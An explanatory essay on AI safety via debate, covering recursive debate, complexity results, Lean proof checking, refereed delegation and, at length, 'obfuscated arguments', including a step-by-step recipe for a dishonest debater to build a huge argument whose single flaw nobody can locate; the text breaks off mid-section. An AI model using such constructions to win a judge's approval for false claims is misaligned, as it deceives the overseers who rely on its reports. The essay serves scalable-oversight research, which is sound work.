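# Obfuscated arguments when the judge is a machine verifier

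## Debate, judges and machine verifiers

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that are too hard for the supervisor to answer alone. Two AI systems argue about a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), with a human judge in mind. Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the wider problem of giving training feedback on work that people can no longer check line by line.

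Much of AI training now relies on a different judge, a computer program. Developers reward models for code that passes automated tests and for mathematical proofs that a checker accepts. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) counts such automatic rewards among the core drivers of recent progress. A machine verifier is a program that accepts or rejects an argument by fixed rules, so rhetoric has no effect on it. But researchers found in 2020 that debate also has a weakness unrelated to rhetoric. A dishonest debater can give a long argument that both sides know is wrong but in which neither can find the error. Whether a machine verifier fixes that weakness depends on how debates work and on how much of the argument the verifier reads.

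### The debate game

The two AI systems, called debaters, see the same question, and each commits to an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. Developers would train the debaters by self-play, a method also used to train chess and Go programs. A model debates a copy of itself many times, and the judge's verdicts supply the reward. After training, developers can skip the debate and use the model's answer.

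Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a choice of holiday. One debater recommends Alaska, the other Bali. Bali is warmer, so the judge favours it until the first debater points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. Each statement gives the judge a new fact, and the debate ends when neither side can add anything that would change the verdict. If the first debater drops Alaska halfway through and proposes Hawaii, they lose, because by switching they concede that Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska.

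The method depends on the claim that in this game it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a debater who lies gives the opponent a winning reply, and two well-trained debaters do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold for some judges and subjects but not others.

### Recursive debate

On a hard question, the judge can't follow the whole argument, so the debaters have to narrow it down. In a recursive debate, one debater splits a claim into subclaims, the opponent picks one to dispute, and the debaters split that one again. The judge rules only on the last small claim.

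*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute over a large code change. One debater wrote the change and defends it, and the other reviews it. The reviewing debater claims that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The coding debater traces the function on that input, step by step, and argues that the value is right. The reviewing debater then disputes one step of the trace, a call to a library function, claiming that the library behaves differently. The coding debater cites the library's documentation. The reviewing debater answers that the production system runs a version the documentation doesn't describe, so the judge now only has to look up a version number.

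The disputed subclaims form a tree, with the original claim ("this change is correct") at the top. The claim about the version number is a leaf, a claim at the bottom of the tree that is small enough for the judge to decide directly. It can settle the whole dispute because the debaters conceded other points as they narrowed the disagreement. The reviewing debater conceded the rest of the trace when it based its whole case on the library call.

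On the podcast AXRP (2021), researcher Beth Barnes pictured one debater holding such a tree in its head while the other walks down it looking for a flawed leaf. If the search ends at a sound leaf, the judge can be confident about the whole tree, including leaves the judge never saw. This assumes that an opponent who wants to find a flaw, and is strong enough to produce the argument itself, will find one if it exists.

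### Completeness, soundness and oracles

Theorists assess a debate protocol, which consists of the rules of the game and the judge's procedure, by two guarantees. Completeness means that an honest debater with a true claim can win, whatever the opponent does. Soundness means that the judge accepts a false claim with at most a small probability. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) require the judge to accept a true claim with probability at least *c* and a false one with probability at most *s*, where *c* is above one half and *s* is below it. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict can then make the probability of error as small as desired.

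In a debate, the judge rejects a false claim because an honest opponent shows what is wrong with it, so soundness holds only if the opponent can do this. When a checker verifies a written proof, there is no opponent, so soundness depends on the checker alone.

Some steps in an argument need an answer from outside it. The theory represents the source of such answers as an oracle, which takes a question and returns yes or no in a single step. Anyone can query the oracle, but nobody can inspect how it reaches an answer. The 2023 paper uses an oracle mainly to stand for human judgment, but also for search results, camera observations and the outputs of other software. The version number in the code dispute is one of these non-human answers. Debaters have access to the oracle too, in the sense that a trained model can often predict what a person would say. Much of the theory is about keeping the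 number of judge's queries small, since each one means asking a real person.

### What a debate can decide in principle

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no questions by the resources needed to answer them. A computation counts as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Three classes of question matter for debate.

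NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a program can check quickly, though finding the proof may be very hard. One example is whether a large sudoku puzzle has a solution, since anyone can check a filled-in grid in moments, however long it took to fill in.

MA is the same idea, except that the checker can toss coins. If the answer is "yes", some proof leads the checker to accept with probability above two thirds. If the answer is "no", the checker accepts any purported proof with probability below one third. Repeating the check reduces the error. The name refers to the wizard Merlin, who supplies the proof, and King Arthur, who checks it with ordinary powers and a coin.

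PSPACE contains the questions that a program can answer with a modest amount of memory, however long it runs. It includes everything in NP and MA, as well as questions such as whether the first player can force a win in Go with a limited number of turns. A "yes" has no obvious short proof, because the winner needs a good reply to every line of play.

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an arbitrary fast program *H* and asked which questions debate could then settle. If one AI system gives a proof *x* and the judge checks it, the answer to question *q* is "yes" when there is an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*) accepts. That is NP. If an opponent may reply with *y*, the answer is "yes" when there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) accepts. More turns lengthen the formula:

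∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

By a textbook theorem, PSPACE is the class of questions that can be expressed as formulas alternating between ∃ ("there is") and ∀ ("for every"), where the number of alternations is polynomial in the length of the question. A debate is such a formula played as a game, with one side choosing the ∃ moves and the other the ∀ moves. The 2018 result follows: for any problem in PSPACE, there is a fast judge with which optimal play gives the right answer. With two debaters, a judge who could check only NP proofs unaided can settle questions that seem far beyond NP.

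The 2018 paper's example of counting primes shows how this works and what it requires. In a small version, there are six primes below 16. A dishonest debater claims seven and must split that into four below 8, which is true, and three from 8 to 15, which is false. The honest debater challenges the false half, and the dishonest debater must split it again. As this repeats, the dishonest debater claims two primes from 12 to 15, then one from 14 to 15, and finally that 15 is prime. The judge, who has only had to add until then, can reject this last claim because 15 is 3 times 5.

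For numbers up to *n* binary digits long, the debate takes about *n* rounds, although the range holds 2ⁿ numbers. But to pick the correct half each round, the honest debater must know how many primes each half contains. The fastest counting method the 2018 paper cites takes roughly 2^(*n*/2) steps. With 200 binary digits, the judge could follow the debate in an afternoon, but the honest debater would need about 10³⁰ steps.

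The theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, so only the judge is limited. Irving and colleagues offered the theorem as an analogy and did not expect trainable systems to reach all of PSPACE. The 2023 paper addresses the assumption of unlimited computing power by requiring that an honest debater be able to win in polynomial time.

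Under this assumption, the judge needs to do very little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted the bits that a judge must read. In their basic construction, one debater writes out an entire computation as a circuit, giving the value at every gate (an elementary operation on two bits). The other debater names one gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's number, its claimed value and its two inputs, and checks that one operation. For a circuit of a million gates, the judge reads about 23 bits, which is enough only because the other debater has found the bad gate. More generally, for every problem that efficient debate can decide, the number of bits needs to grow only with the logarithm of the question's length.

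### A person, an imitation of a person, or a program

*H* in the theorem is a program, but the 2018 proposal uses it to represent a person. People can judge claims that no one has formalised, for example that a contract clause is ambiguous or that a statistical assumption is reasonable. They also tire, cost money and have belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion.

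Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues expected a trained model to judge most debates. Such a model learns from people's verdicts to predict what a person would decide, and developers can test it by comparing its verdicts with people's on the same debates. It is fast and cheap to run. Although it is a program, it is not a machine verifier in the sense used here, because it relies on patterns learned from people's verdicts, and a debater can look for cases where those patterns lead it to the wrong verdict.

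The experiment in the 2018 paper is a small example of this, though its judge learned from labelled images and not from human verdicts. The judge was a neural network that recognised handwritten digits from six visible pixels. Two debaters saw the whole digit, committed to rival labels and took turns revealing pixels. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of debate, because the judge was now choosing between two labels instead of ten. When any wrong guess among the ten counted as a win for the liar, the honest debater won 74.4% of the time. The successful lies were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9. It was easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, probably because debaters could reveal only bright pixels, so the honest one could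 not show the dark gap where an 8 would have a stroke.

An exact program applies stated rules and gives the same verdict every time. The 2018 paper uses the rules of Go as its example, since a novice or a few lines of code can determine who won a game between players far stronger than any human. Another example is a test runner, which executes code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, so its verdict covers only those inputs. The most important exact judge for hidden errors is the proof checker, which accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the stated axioms by the stated rules.

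### How a proof checker works

Irving and colleagues imagined a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics that the human judge has never studied. One debater says that the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. The other defends the lemma, and they narrow the dispute to one inference simple enough for the judge to check without knowing what all the words mean. A proof checker checks every inference in the same proof, once someone has translated it into a formal language.

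Lean, the system behind many recent computer-checked proofs, is an example of a machine verifier. A person or an AI system writes definitions, theorems and proofs in a rich programming language. Helper programs called tactics fill in routine steps by searching libraries and simplifying expressions. Another component translates the result into a much plainer core language, where a proof is a tree of deductions. Each node is a statement that must be an axiom, an already proved theorem, or the result of applying an inference rule to the statements beneath it. For example, one rule allows "Q" to be concluded from "P" and "if P then Q". If the statements beneath "Q" are "P" and "if R then Q" instead, the rule doesn't apply and the checker rejects the proof, even if Q is true.

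The part of Lean that does this checking is called the kernel, and it is deliberately small. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026), which reports a large proof of this kind, explains that users need not trust the surrounding automation, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof the automation produces. *What is the kernel?*, a guide for people who want to write their own checker, gives the principle its usual name, the de Bruijn criterion, which says that trust in a result should depend only on a small program that checks the proof, however complicated the search for that proof was. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare the arrangement to cryptography, where an untrusted prover hands a certificate to a verifier. A proof checker therefore resembles the judge in NP described above.

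Mathematicians already use machine verifiers to work with people and programs they have no particular reason to trust. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner et al., 2025) describes how more than fifty contributors, many of them strangers to one another, settled 22,028,942 questions about which algebraic laws imply which others. Lean checked 10,657 proofs of implications and 586,925 refutations, and programs outside Lean derived the rest from these. Contributors could use any tool to find a proof, including AI.

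The kernel itself may contain a bug, so Bolan and colleagues also ran their proofs through a second, separately written checker. Lean's reference manual recommends more precautions when the source of a proof may be trying to deceive, and it treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as such a case. The precautions are building the proof in an isolated environment, comparing the theorem with a trusted copy of the statement, and checking the proof with independent kernels. A person still has to check that the formal statement means what everyone takes it to mean.

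A machine verifier can therefore be used in two ways. It can check a single leaf at the bottom of a recursive debate without error, but a debater still has to steer the debate to the right leaf. It can also check a complete formal proof, in which case nobody has to find the flaw, but somebody must first write out every step in a language the verifier can process. Which of these differences matter when nobody can find the flaw?

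## How an argument can be wrong when nobody can find the error

The problem turned up in debates between people that a team at OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019. People who knew physics argued in front of judges who didn't, and the team changed the rules whenever a liar found a way to win. The debaters stood in for future AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare this to hiring a physicist whose pay depends on how good the answers look to a layperson, which gives the physicist little reason to get them right. New rules dealt with most of the liars' tricks, but in 2020 Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that no rule change had fixed one of them.

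### Debates about icebergs

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems. One is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts. The level stays the same. Floating ice pushes aside its own weight of water, and the meltwater has that same weight, so it fills exactly the space that the ice took up below the surface. The bubble doesn't change this because the air in it weighs almost nothing.

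Questions like this need little calculation and have one right answer, yet they confuse attentive people. The team avoided problems that needed much formal mathematics because they were fairly confident that debate would work on them. They also had trouble with a question about slinkies. Videos clearly show what a slinky does, but none of the debaters could explain why.

In each debate, one person honestly defended the right answer while the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. The early debates, in free text, didn't work reliably even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Barnes and Christiano also describe a screening test for judges recruited online, who were often inattentive. To pass, people had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least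 one easy physics problem wrong. The physics requirement kept the debate questions hard for them.

One trick was to evade questions. In a debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had an uneven density. To avoid answering, the opponent pretended not to understand what "density varying" meant and asked a new question. A judge who knows no physics can't tell which question matters.

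The team responded by structuring the rounds so that each debater supports their position with two to four short claims and lists objections to the other's claims. As in any recursive debate, the next round covers only one claim and one objection to it. In a later version, a debater who wants to choose the next dispute must give up a small part of their score. Barnes explained to AXRP host Daniel Filan that a debater who knows of a real mistake can do this several times, reach the mistake, win and recover the points, while one who keeps disputing a sound argument only loses points.

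Narrow rounds made another trick easier, because a short claim out of context is often ambiguous. One dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, and the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means the ice alone, its displacement increases, but the tub needn't overflow, because the ice only takes up space that the air had filled. If "the iceberg" means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the tub overflow, but there is no increase. The debater could switch to whichever meaning made the challenged claim true.

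Cross-examination remedies this. When an AI debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant, and the copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute. If it always gives the same meaning, one of the two claims is false under that meaning, and the honest debater attacks that one. If its answers vary, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. People can't be copied, so the team devised two substitutes for use with human debaters. In one, a teammate who has seen the debate only up to the disputed statement answers the question. In the other, a debater surprised by an answer may replay the debate from that point.

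In 2019, Barnes and colleagues had already noticed a further problem with their rules, which counted an argument as correct if the opponent couldn't point to a flaw in it. A liar could make up a very large, slightly flawed argument, and an opponent who was sure it contained a mistake but didn't know where would lose.

### What makes an argument obfuscated

Barnes and Christiano called these obfuscated arguments and gave conditions that define them:

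- Both debaters know that the conclusion is false.
- A small number of flawed steps makes the argument invalid.
- The argument is so large that a search without clues is unlikely to reach a flaw.
- Neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the honest one can only reply that every step has a small chance of being wrong.

The liar can also claim that the honest debater's own argument contains a hidden mistake. The honest debater would like to answer that anyone competent would have found such a mistake by now, so the liar's failure to name one is good evidence that there is none. The problem also depends on this answer being unavailable. The answer may be untrue, or the honest debater may not know whether it is true. Or they may know it from long experience with similar problems but be unable to turn that experience into steps a judge can check.

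Theorists already knew that debate could fail when good play required too much computation. Barnes and Christiano added that people could often build arguments that caused this failure in plain English, about everyday mechanics. They drew up argument trees for false answers to three questions, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. One tree began with the false answer "It speeds up", which would follow if the answers to two sub-questions were both yes. Each of these rested on further sub-questions. At the early branches it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it without checking every node. As far as they could tell, they could build such a tree for every physics question they had been studying.

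### A recipe for building one

The liar doesn't need to know where the flaw will end up. Barnes and Christiano give a general procedure:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Pick a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong. It should sound like something an honest debater would bring up. It should also be substantial enough to help your case if it is false and you are allowed to assume it.
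3. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer.
4. Do the same for the claims you now have to defend, many times over.

At the end, either the claim you are defending happens to be true, or you have collected many false claims that you are allowed to assume. Those false claims make it easy to support a false answer.

The version in formal logic makes the procedure exact. Let F be the false conclusion, and let A be a statement that, as far as either debater can tell, has a 50% chance of being true. The liar claims "A" and "if A then F". Together these claims imply F, so one of them must be false. An "if … then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so the second claim is false if A is true, and the first is false if A is false. An opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which claim to attack.

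The liar then splits both claims again, using two more uncertain statements, B and C. To support "A", they claim "if B then A" and "if (if B then A) then A". To support "if A then F", they do the same with C. The tree now has four leaves:

| Leaf | When it is false |
|---|---|
| If B then A | A is false and B is true |
| If (if B then A) then A | A is false and B is false |
| If C then (if A then F) | A is true and C is true |
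| If (if C then (if A then F)) then (if A then F) | A is true and C is false |

Exactly one leaf is false, whichever of A, B and C are true. If the three statements are independent, each leaf has a one in four chance of being the false one. Each further level doubles the number of leaves, but still only one is false. A tree with twenty levels has 1,048,576 leaves. Every inference in it is valid, so the false leaf is its only error.

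This works only while the liar has statements that neither debater can decide. An honest debater who knew whether A was true would know which half to attack, and one who also knew about B and C would know which leaf to attack. Large numbers provide a supply of such statements.

### Composite, with no factor named

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to code-breakers. It is the product of two large primes, which nobody has published. The debaters argue over whether the number has any factors besides 1 and itself.

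The honest debater can prove that a number is composite without finding its factors. By Fermat's little theorem, if *p* is a prime larger than 2, then 2^(*p*−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by *p*. So if 221 were prime, 2²²⁰ would leave remainder 1 when divided by 221. The remainder can be worked out from 2²⁴, which is 16,777,216, or 221 × 75,915 + 1. This leaves remainder 1, and so does any power of it. Since 220 is 9 × 24 + 4, 2²²⁰ equals (2²⁴)⁹ × 2⁴. Its remainder is 1 × 16, or 16, so 221 is composite.

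This calculation doesn't reveal that 221 is 13 × 17. For a number of 617 digits, a computer can find the remainder in a fraction of a second, using about two thousand squarings. A remainder of 1 would have been inconclusive, since a few composite numbers, such as 341, also give 1, but any other remainder proves that the number is composite. The honest debater's case therefore consists of the test result, a lemma such as Fermat's theorem, and a proof that the lemma makes a "composite" result reliable.

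The dishonest debater says that the number has no factors, and splits this into the subclaims that there is no factor below some number X and none at X or above. The subclaims only have to cover the numbers up to the square root, because every composite number has a factor in that range. For 221, they could be that nothing from 2 to 7 divides it and that nothing from 8 to 14 does. The honest debater tries a few divisions, finds 13 and attacks the second subclaim.

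For RSA-2048, the range goes up to about 10³⁰⁸. The liar picks X so that, as far as either debater can tell, a factor is equally likely to be on either side. The honest debater knows that one subclaim is false but can't say which. If they could always tell, they could keep halving the range and find the factor after about a thousand rounds. Reliably winning this debate is therefore as hard as factoring RSA-2048. If they guess instead, they have to guess right about a thousand times in a row. The prime-counting debate had the same difficulty.

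The liar can make the same complaint by saying that there is a mistake somewhere in the honest debater's proof about the primality test, but that they can't find it either.

### How hard factoring is in late 2026

The example depends on the debaters being unable to factor large numbers, and AI systems made progress in cryptography during 2026. In September, the Anthropic engineer Stephen Weis used Claude to factor RSA-896, a challenge number of 270 digits. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics processors, and that the run took ten days and about 30 processor-years. The algorithm was already known, and the computation it needs rises steeply with the size of the number. The usual formula for the number field sieve, the fastest published method, suggests that RSA-2048 would take tens of billions of times as much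 work, on the order of a trillion processor-years.

In November, AI agents at Google DeepMind found cheaper attacks on 1,024-bit RSA keys, an older and shorter size. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remained secure (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*).

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement doesn't name an algorithm, and the companies are withholding their methods. Outside experts disagree about what is affected. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had been briefed and advised people to assume that the weaknesses affect anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common basis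 for encryption. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda read the US government's advice as a warning about the smaller elliptic curves, partly because the advice still permits some uses of RSA. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, finds that the public wording doesn't settle the question.

No one has published a way to factor RSA-2048, though a laboratory may know more than it has disclosed. If the debaters could factor it, the honest one would name a factor and win. The liar would then need a different hard question but could build the argument the same way.

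### What the judge sees

An honest debate and a dishonest one can look almost identical to a judge. In both, the debaters disagree about whether a long argument is too likely to contain a flaw for the judge to trust it, and neither points to a particular step. When the judge checks individual steps, all of them turn out to be correct if the argument is honest, and almost all do if it is dishonest.

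Suppose a false argument has a million leaves, and one of them is false. A judge who checks a thousand leaves at random has a 0.1% chance of finding the false one. Otherwise, the judge sees a thousand correct leaves, exactly as with an honest argument. To have an even chance of finding the error, the judge would have to check half a million leaves.

Random checks work on arguments that can tolerate a few errors. If the conclusion fails only when at least 1% of the leaves are false, a thousand checks miss all the false leaves with probability at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, about 1 in 23,000. Barnes and Christiano therefore exempted two kinds of argument from their pessimism: those small enough for a random search to find a single flaw, and those that are wrong only if they contain many flaws. They believed many important decisions can't be justified by either kind.

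A judge who distrusted every long argument that a single error would ruin would also reject honest ones. When Barnes and Christiano began drawing honest arguments as trees for comparison, they reached around 30 nodes with less than half the tree written out. The opponent could attack such a tree by expressing a little doubt everywhere. At the leaves, the honest debater was almost 100% confident and the opponent was never less than 96% confident. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim about physics, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. Small doubts also add up. If an argument needs 30 independent steps and each has a 96% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 29%.

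A judge also can't rely on whether the argument matches how the debater reached the answer, because honest experts often reach an answer by intuition or a shortcut and then have to build a longer argument for someone who doesn't share the intuition.

### Doubts and objections

Barnes and Christiano didn't believe factoring itself would defeat a debate. Searching for mistakes in a proof that a primality test works is far easier than searching through the possible factors of RSA-2048. The honest debater could point this out, and the judge could then treat the liar's failure to find a mistake as evidence that the proof is sound. A reader asked in the comments why the judge couldn't just verify every step of the honest proof. In this case the judge could, because the proof is short. The rules could also ban arguments that depend on a problem known to be hard. But Barnes and Christiano thought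 the physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones, and noted that people have believed some incorrect mathematical proofs for years.

The physics evidence is thin, however. Barnes told Filan in 2021 that the team hadn't robustly shown by experiment that debaters could construct obfuscated arguments. The team had written a number of them, reviewed them and concluded that a person could get good at it with practice. One commenter noticed that in the debate about the ball, the honest debater spread their doubt evenly over the subclaims, as would anyone who knew only that the conclusion was false. The commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the transcripts. The reply was that nobody had tested this systematically, so a better physicist might have gone straight to the mistake.

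The same commenter suggested that the honest debater could respond by starting a second debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. The person who replied agreed that this was the obvious next step but doubted that it would be enough. Someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another will stay clean. That feeling can be well founded, but it doesn't break down into steps that a judge can check. Barnes told Filan that in mechanics she might find it fishy if a debater reasoned about forces where an argument from energy would be simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like.

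In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, and they could agree on which step is flawed if they found it. Another commenter objected that most bad arguments come from clashing worldviews, whose holders will never agree on whether each step is valid. That is a real but separate difficulty for debates between people.

The problem also affects iterated amplification, a related method in which a model answers a hard question by dividing it into smaller ones for copies of itself. The method has no opposing debaters, but some of the smaller questions may be ones the model can't answer. A reply in the comments explained that when such a tree of questions gives a wrong result, it can be hard to tell from a good one unless someone unpacks the whole tree.

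### What limited debaters can establish

Cross-examination extended the theorem of Irving and colleagues from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes questions whose proofs are exponentially long. Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that trained models would partly make up for their limited computing power by finding clever ways to represent huge problems. A model could then spell out only the parts of its reasoning that the judge needed to see.

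By 2020 Barnes and Christiano considered this too optimistic. If the honest debater's computing power is limited, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater could verify with its own resources. In complexity theory terms, limiting debaters to polynomial time reduces the method's power from PSPACE or NEXP to MA. They offered this as an analogy, not a theorem about trained models.

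One commenter suggested that each debater write out a detailed argument at the start, in language the judge understands, so that the opponent could quote any passage and demand the sentences that support it. The reply was that this works and is close to how debate would probably run in practice, but only if the argument is short enough to write down. A debater can write a proof with a million steps but not one with 2²⁰⁰, and the original hope was that debate could settle questions with proofs that large by examining a single path through the tree. With written arguments, debate is reduced to a judge checking a proof of manageable length, which is how MA is defined. Finding that proof may still be very hard, though training might do it through a long search.

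Barnes and Christiano thought the limit to MA had caused serious trouble even in their debates between people, although MA contains many hard problems. Experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer, but they can much less often write, in a reasonable time, an argument that makes the answer 90% certain and that a layperson can check at every step. An expert has concepts that keep the reasoning short, and trusts them partly because they have worked before. Without those concepts, the argument becomes long and unwieldy, and the expert may be no better than anyone else at finding a mistake in it. A trained model could have the same difficulty justifying knowledge it learned from patterns in its data.

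They concluded that debate might let people verify arguments too large for them to understand unaided, but that these arguments might still have to be small compared with the computation used in training. One way forward was to find a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably locate flaws, which later protocols such as prover-estimator debate pursued. Another was to find reasons to trust what a model has learned from data without arguing for each conclusion.

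They also noted that nobody needs an elaborate debate if the judge can check enough steps to tell an honest argument from an obfuscated one. Both sides can instead write out their entire proofs, and a checker can search them for flaws. The checker they had in mind was a machine-learning model trained to imitate a person.

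## The view that a proof checker removes the problem

In a debate, a claim stands unless the opponent can show the judge what is wrong with it. Obfuscated arguments win under that rule because the opponent knows there is a flaw but can't find it. A proof checker instead rejects every claim that doesn't come with a proof. The burden is therefore on whoever makes the claim, and no opponent is needed to find flaws.

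### What happens to the liar's tree

Suppose the liar's tree has four leaves, one of them false. A proof checker accepts the inferences above the leaves, which are valid, but it also requires a proof of each leaf. If the axioms are true, the false leaf has no proof, so the liar can never complete the argument. The checker rejects any unproved leaf, true or false, so it doesn't show which leaf is false, but nobody needs to know that to reject the argument.

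A larger tree makes the liar's task harder. After twenty levels of splitting, the liar must give the proof checker about a million proofs, one of which is impossible.

Lean makes missing proofs easy to spot. An author can leave a gap by typing "sorry" where a proof should be, and the rest of the file still compiles. But a single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and the gap appears in that list. So does any axiom the author added to cover a step they couldn't prove.

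A proof checker also helps honest arguments. It assigns no probabilities and takes no objections as input, so an opponent can no longer win by spreading doubt over every step or claiming there is a mistake they can't locate.

Barnes and Christiano remarked that written-out proofs would make an elaborate debate unnecessary, but the checker they had in mind was a model that imitates a person, which would be a much weaker judge than a formal proof checker. Such a model decides whether a step looks right, and the liar chose each step of the obfuscated argument to look right. The model would also make random errors. If it wrongly flagged one sound step in 10,000, it would raise about a hundred false alarms in a sound proof of a million steps.

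### The factoring dispute before a proof checker

In the dispute over RSA-2048, the honest debater says that the number is composite. They can submit a certificate, a piece of data that makes a claim easy to check, and it has two parts. One is a proof of Fermat's theorem, which Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, already contains. The other is the calculation showing that the remainder isn't 1. For the small example of 221, the calculation looks like this:

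| Power of 2 | 2¹ | 2³ | 2⁶ | 2¹³ | 2²⁷ | 2⁵⁵ | 2¹¹⁰ | 2²²⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder after division by 221 | 2 | 8 | 64 | 15 | 8 | 128 | 30 | 16 |

Each power comes from squaring the one before it and, if the new exponent is odd, doubling the result. The checker confirms the step from 2⁵⁵ to 2¹¹⁰ by multiplying 128 by 128 and comparing the answer with 74 × 221 + 30. The calculation for RSA-2048 has the same form, with 2,047 steps instead of seven. Writing out every quotient and remainder takes about 2.5 million digits, which a computer can check in seconds.

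The dishonest debater has to prove that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and none from X up to its square root. One of these subclaims is false, so it has no proof. The other is true, but the debater can't prove it either. Trying every number in the range might take some 10³⁰⁸ divisions, and factoring RSA-2048 would reveal the factors that the debater says don't exist.

A proof of the true half would even help the honest debater. If nothing below X divides the number, and the number is composite, then it must have a factor at X or above, which refutes the other half of the liar's case. The honest debater never has to say anything about X.

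### Narrowing a dispute to one step

A proof checker has to process every step, which takes time when an argument is very long. Refereed delegation and doubly-efficient debate keep the opponent, so the judge examines only one step. Both designs also prevent the liar from obfuscating.

The cryptographers Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum developed refereed delegation for cloud computing. In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011), a client with a weak computer sends the same program to several servers. The client must get the correct output as long as at least one server is honest. If two servers return different outputs, the client acts as referee and looks for a step where their computations differ.

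Suppose the program is the calculation for 221. The honest server returns 16. The dishonest one returns 1, which would leave the test inconclusive. Its list of remainders matches the table up to 2⁵⁵, then gives 118 for 2¹¹⁰ and 1 for 2²²⁰. The last step is correct because 118 × 118 = 63 × 221 + 1, so the only error is in the step from 2⁵⁵ to 2¹¹⁰.

The referee first asks both servers for the remainder of 2¹³. Both return 15, so they must disagree at a later step. Both also return 128 for 2⁵⁵. For 2¹¹⁰, one returns 30 and the other 118. The servers now agree on one line and disagree on the next, so the referee can check that single step. It squares 128, gets a remainder of 30 and rejects the output of the dishonest server, which returned 118.

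This is a bisection, because each question roughly halves the stretch of computation in dispute. A program that runs for a trillion steps needs only about 40 questions. Each time, the servers send a hash of their memory instead of its whole contents. A hash is a short fingerprint that in practice changes whenever any part of the memory changes. At the end, the referee needs only the few memory cells that the disputed step reads, and can use the hash to confirm that those cells belong to the state both servers agreed on.

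The liar can't obfuscate here because the honest server has run the program and so has the correct state at every step. The server can find which half contains the error by comparing the liar's answer with its own. The liar also can't choose how to split the dispute, because the program fixes what each intermediate state should be. The author of an obfuscated argument, by contrast, picks subclaims that neither side can decide.

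This works only if the honest server can run the program. Someone could also test RSA-2048 with a program that tries every divisor in turn and records whether it has found a factor. The record at divisor X shows whether there is a factor below X, which is the liar's subclaim. Bisecting that program would reproduce the obfuscated debate, because neither side could do the 10³⁰⁸ divisions.

The method works on ordinary software. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) describes Quin, a prototype for Windows programs. The researchers tried it on live cloud servers and found it efficient for both the servers and the client. The client's role is simple enough for a program to perform. In *Refereed Delegation of Computation Using Smart Contracts*, the referee is a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, so the judge is a machine verifier.

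Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved in 2023 that bisection also works as a debate. One debater states what the computer's memory contains halfway through the computation, and the opponent says which half is wrong. To decide, the opponent reruns both halves, then both halves of the disputed half, and so on. The reruns add up to about twice the length of the original computation, so an honest opponent needs little more computing power than the debater who made the claim. In this version the judge reads the full memory contents at every round, which is a lot of reading if the program uses a lot of memory.

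### Writing out the whole argument

The main design in the 2023 paper, doubly-efficient debate, avoids that expense. The name refers to the fact that both the debaters and the judge work within modest limits. For deterministic computations, which give the same result every time they run, the debate has three moves:

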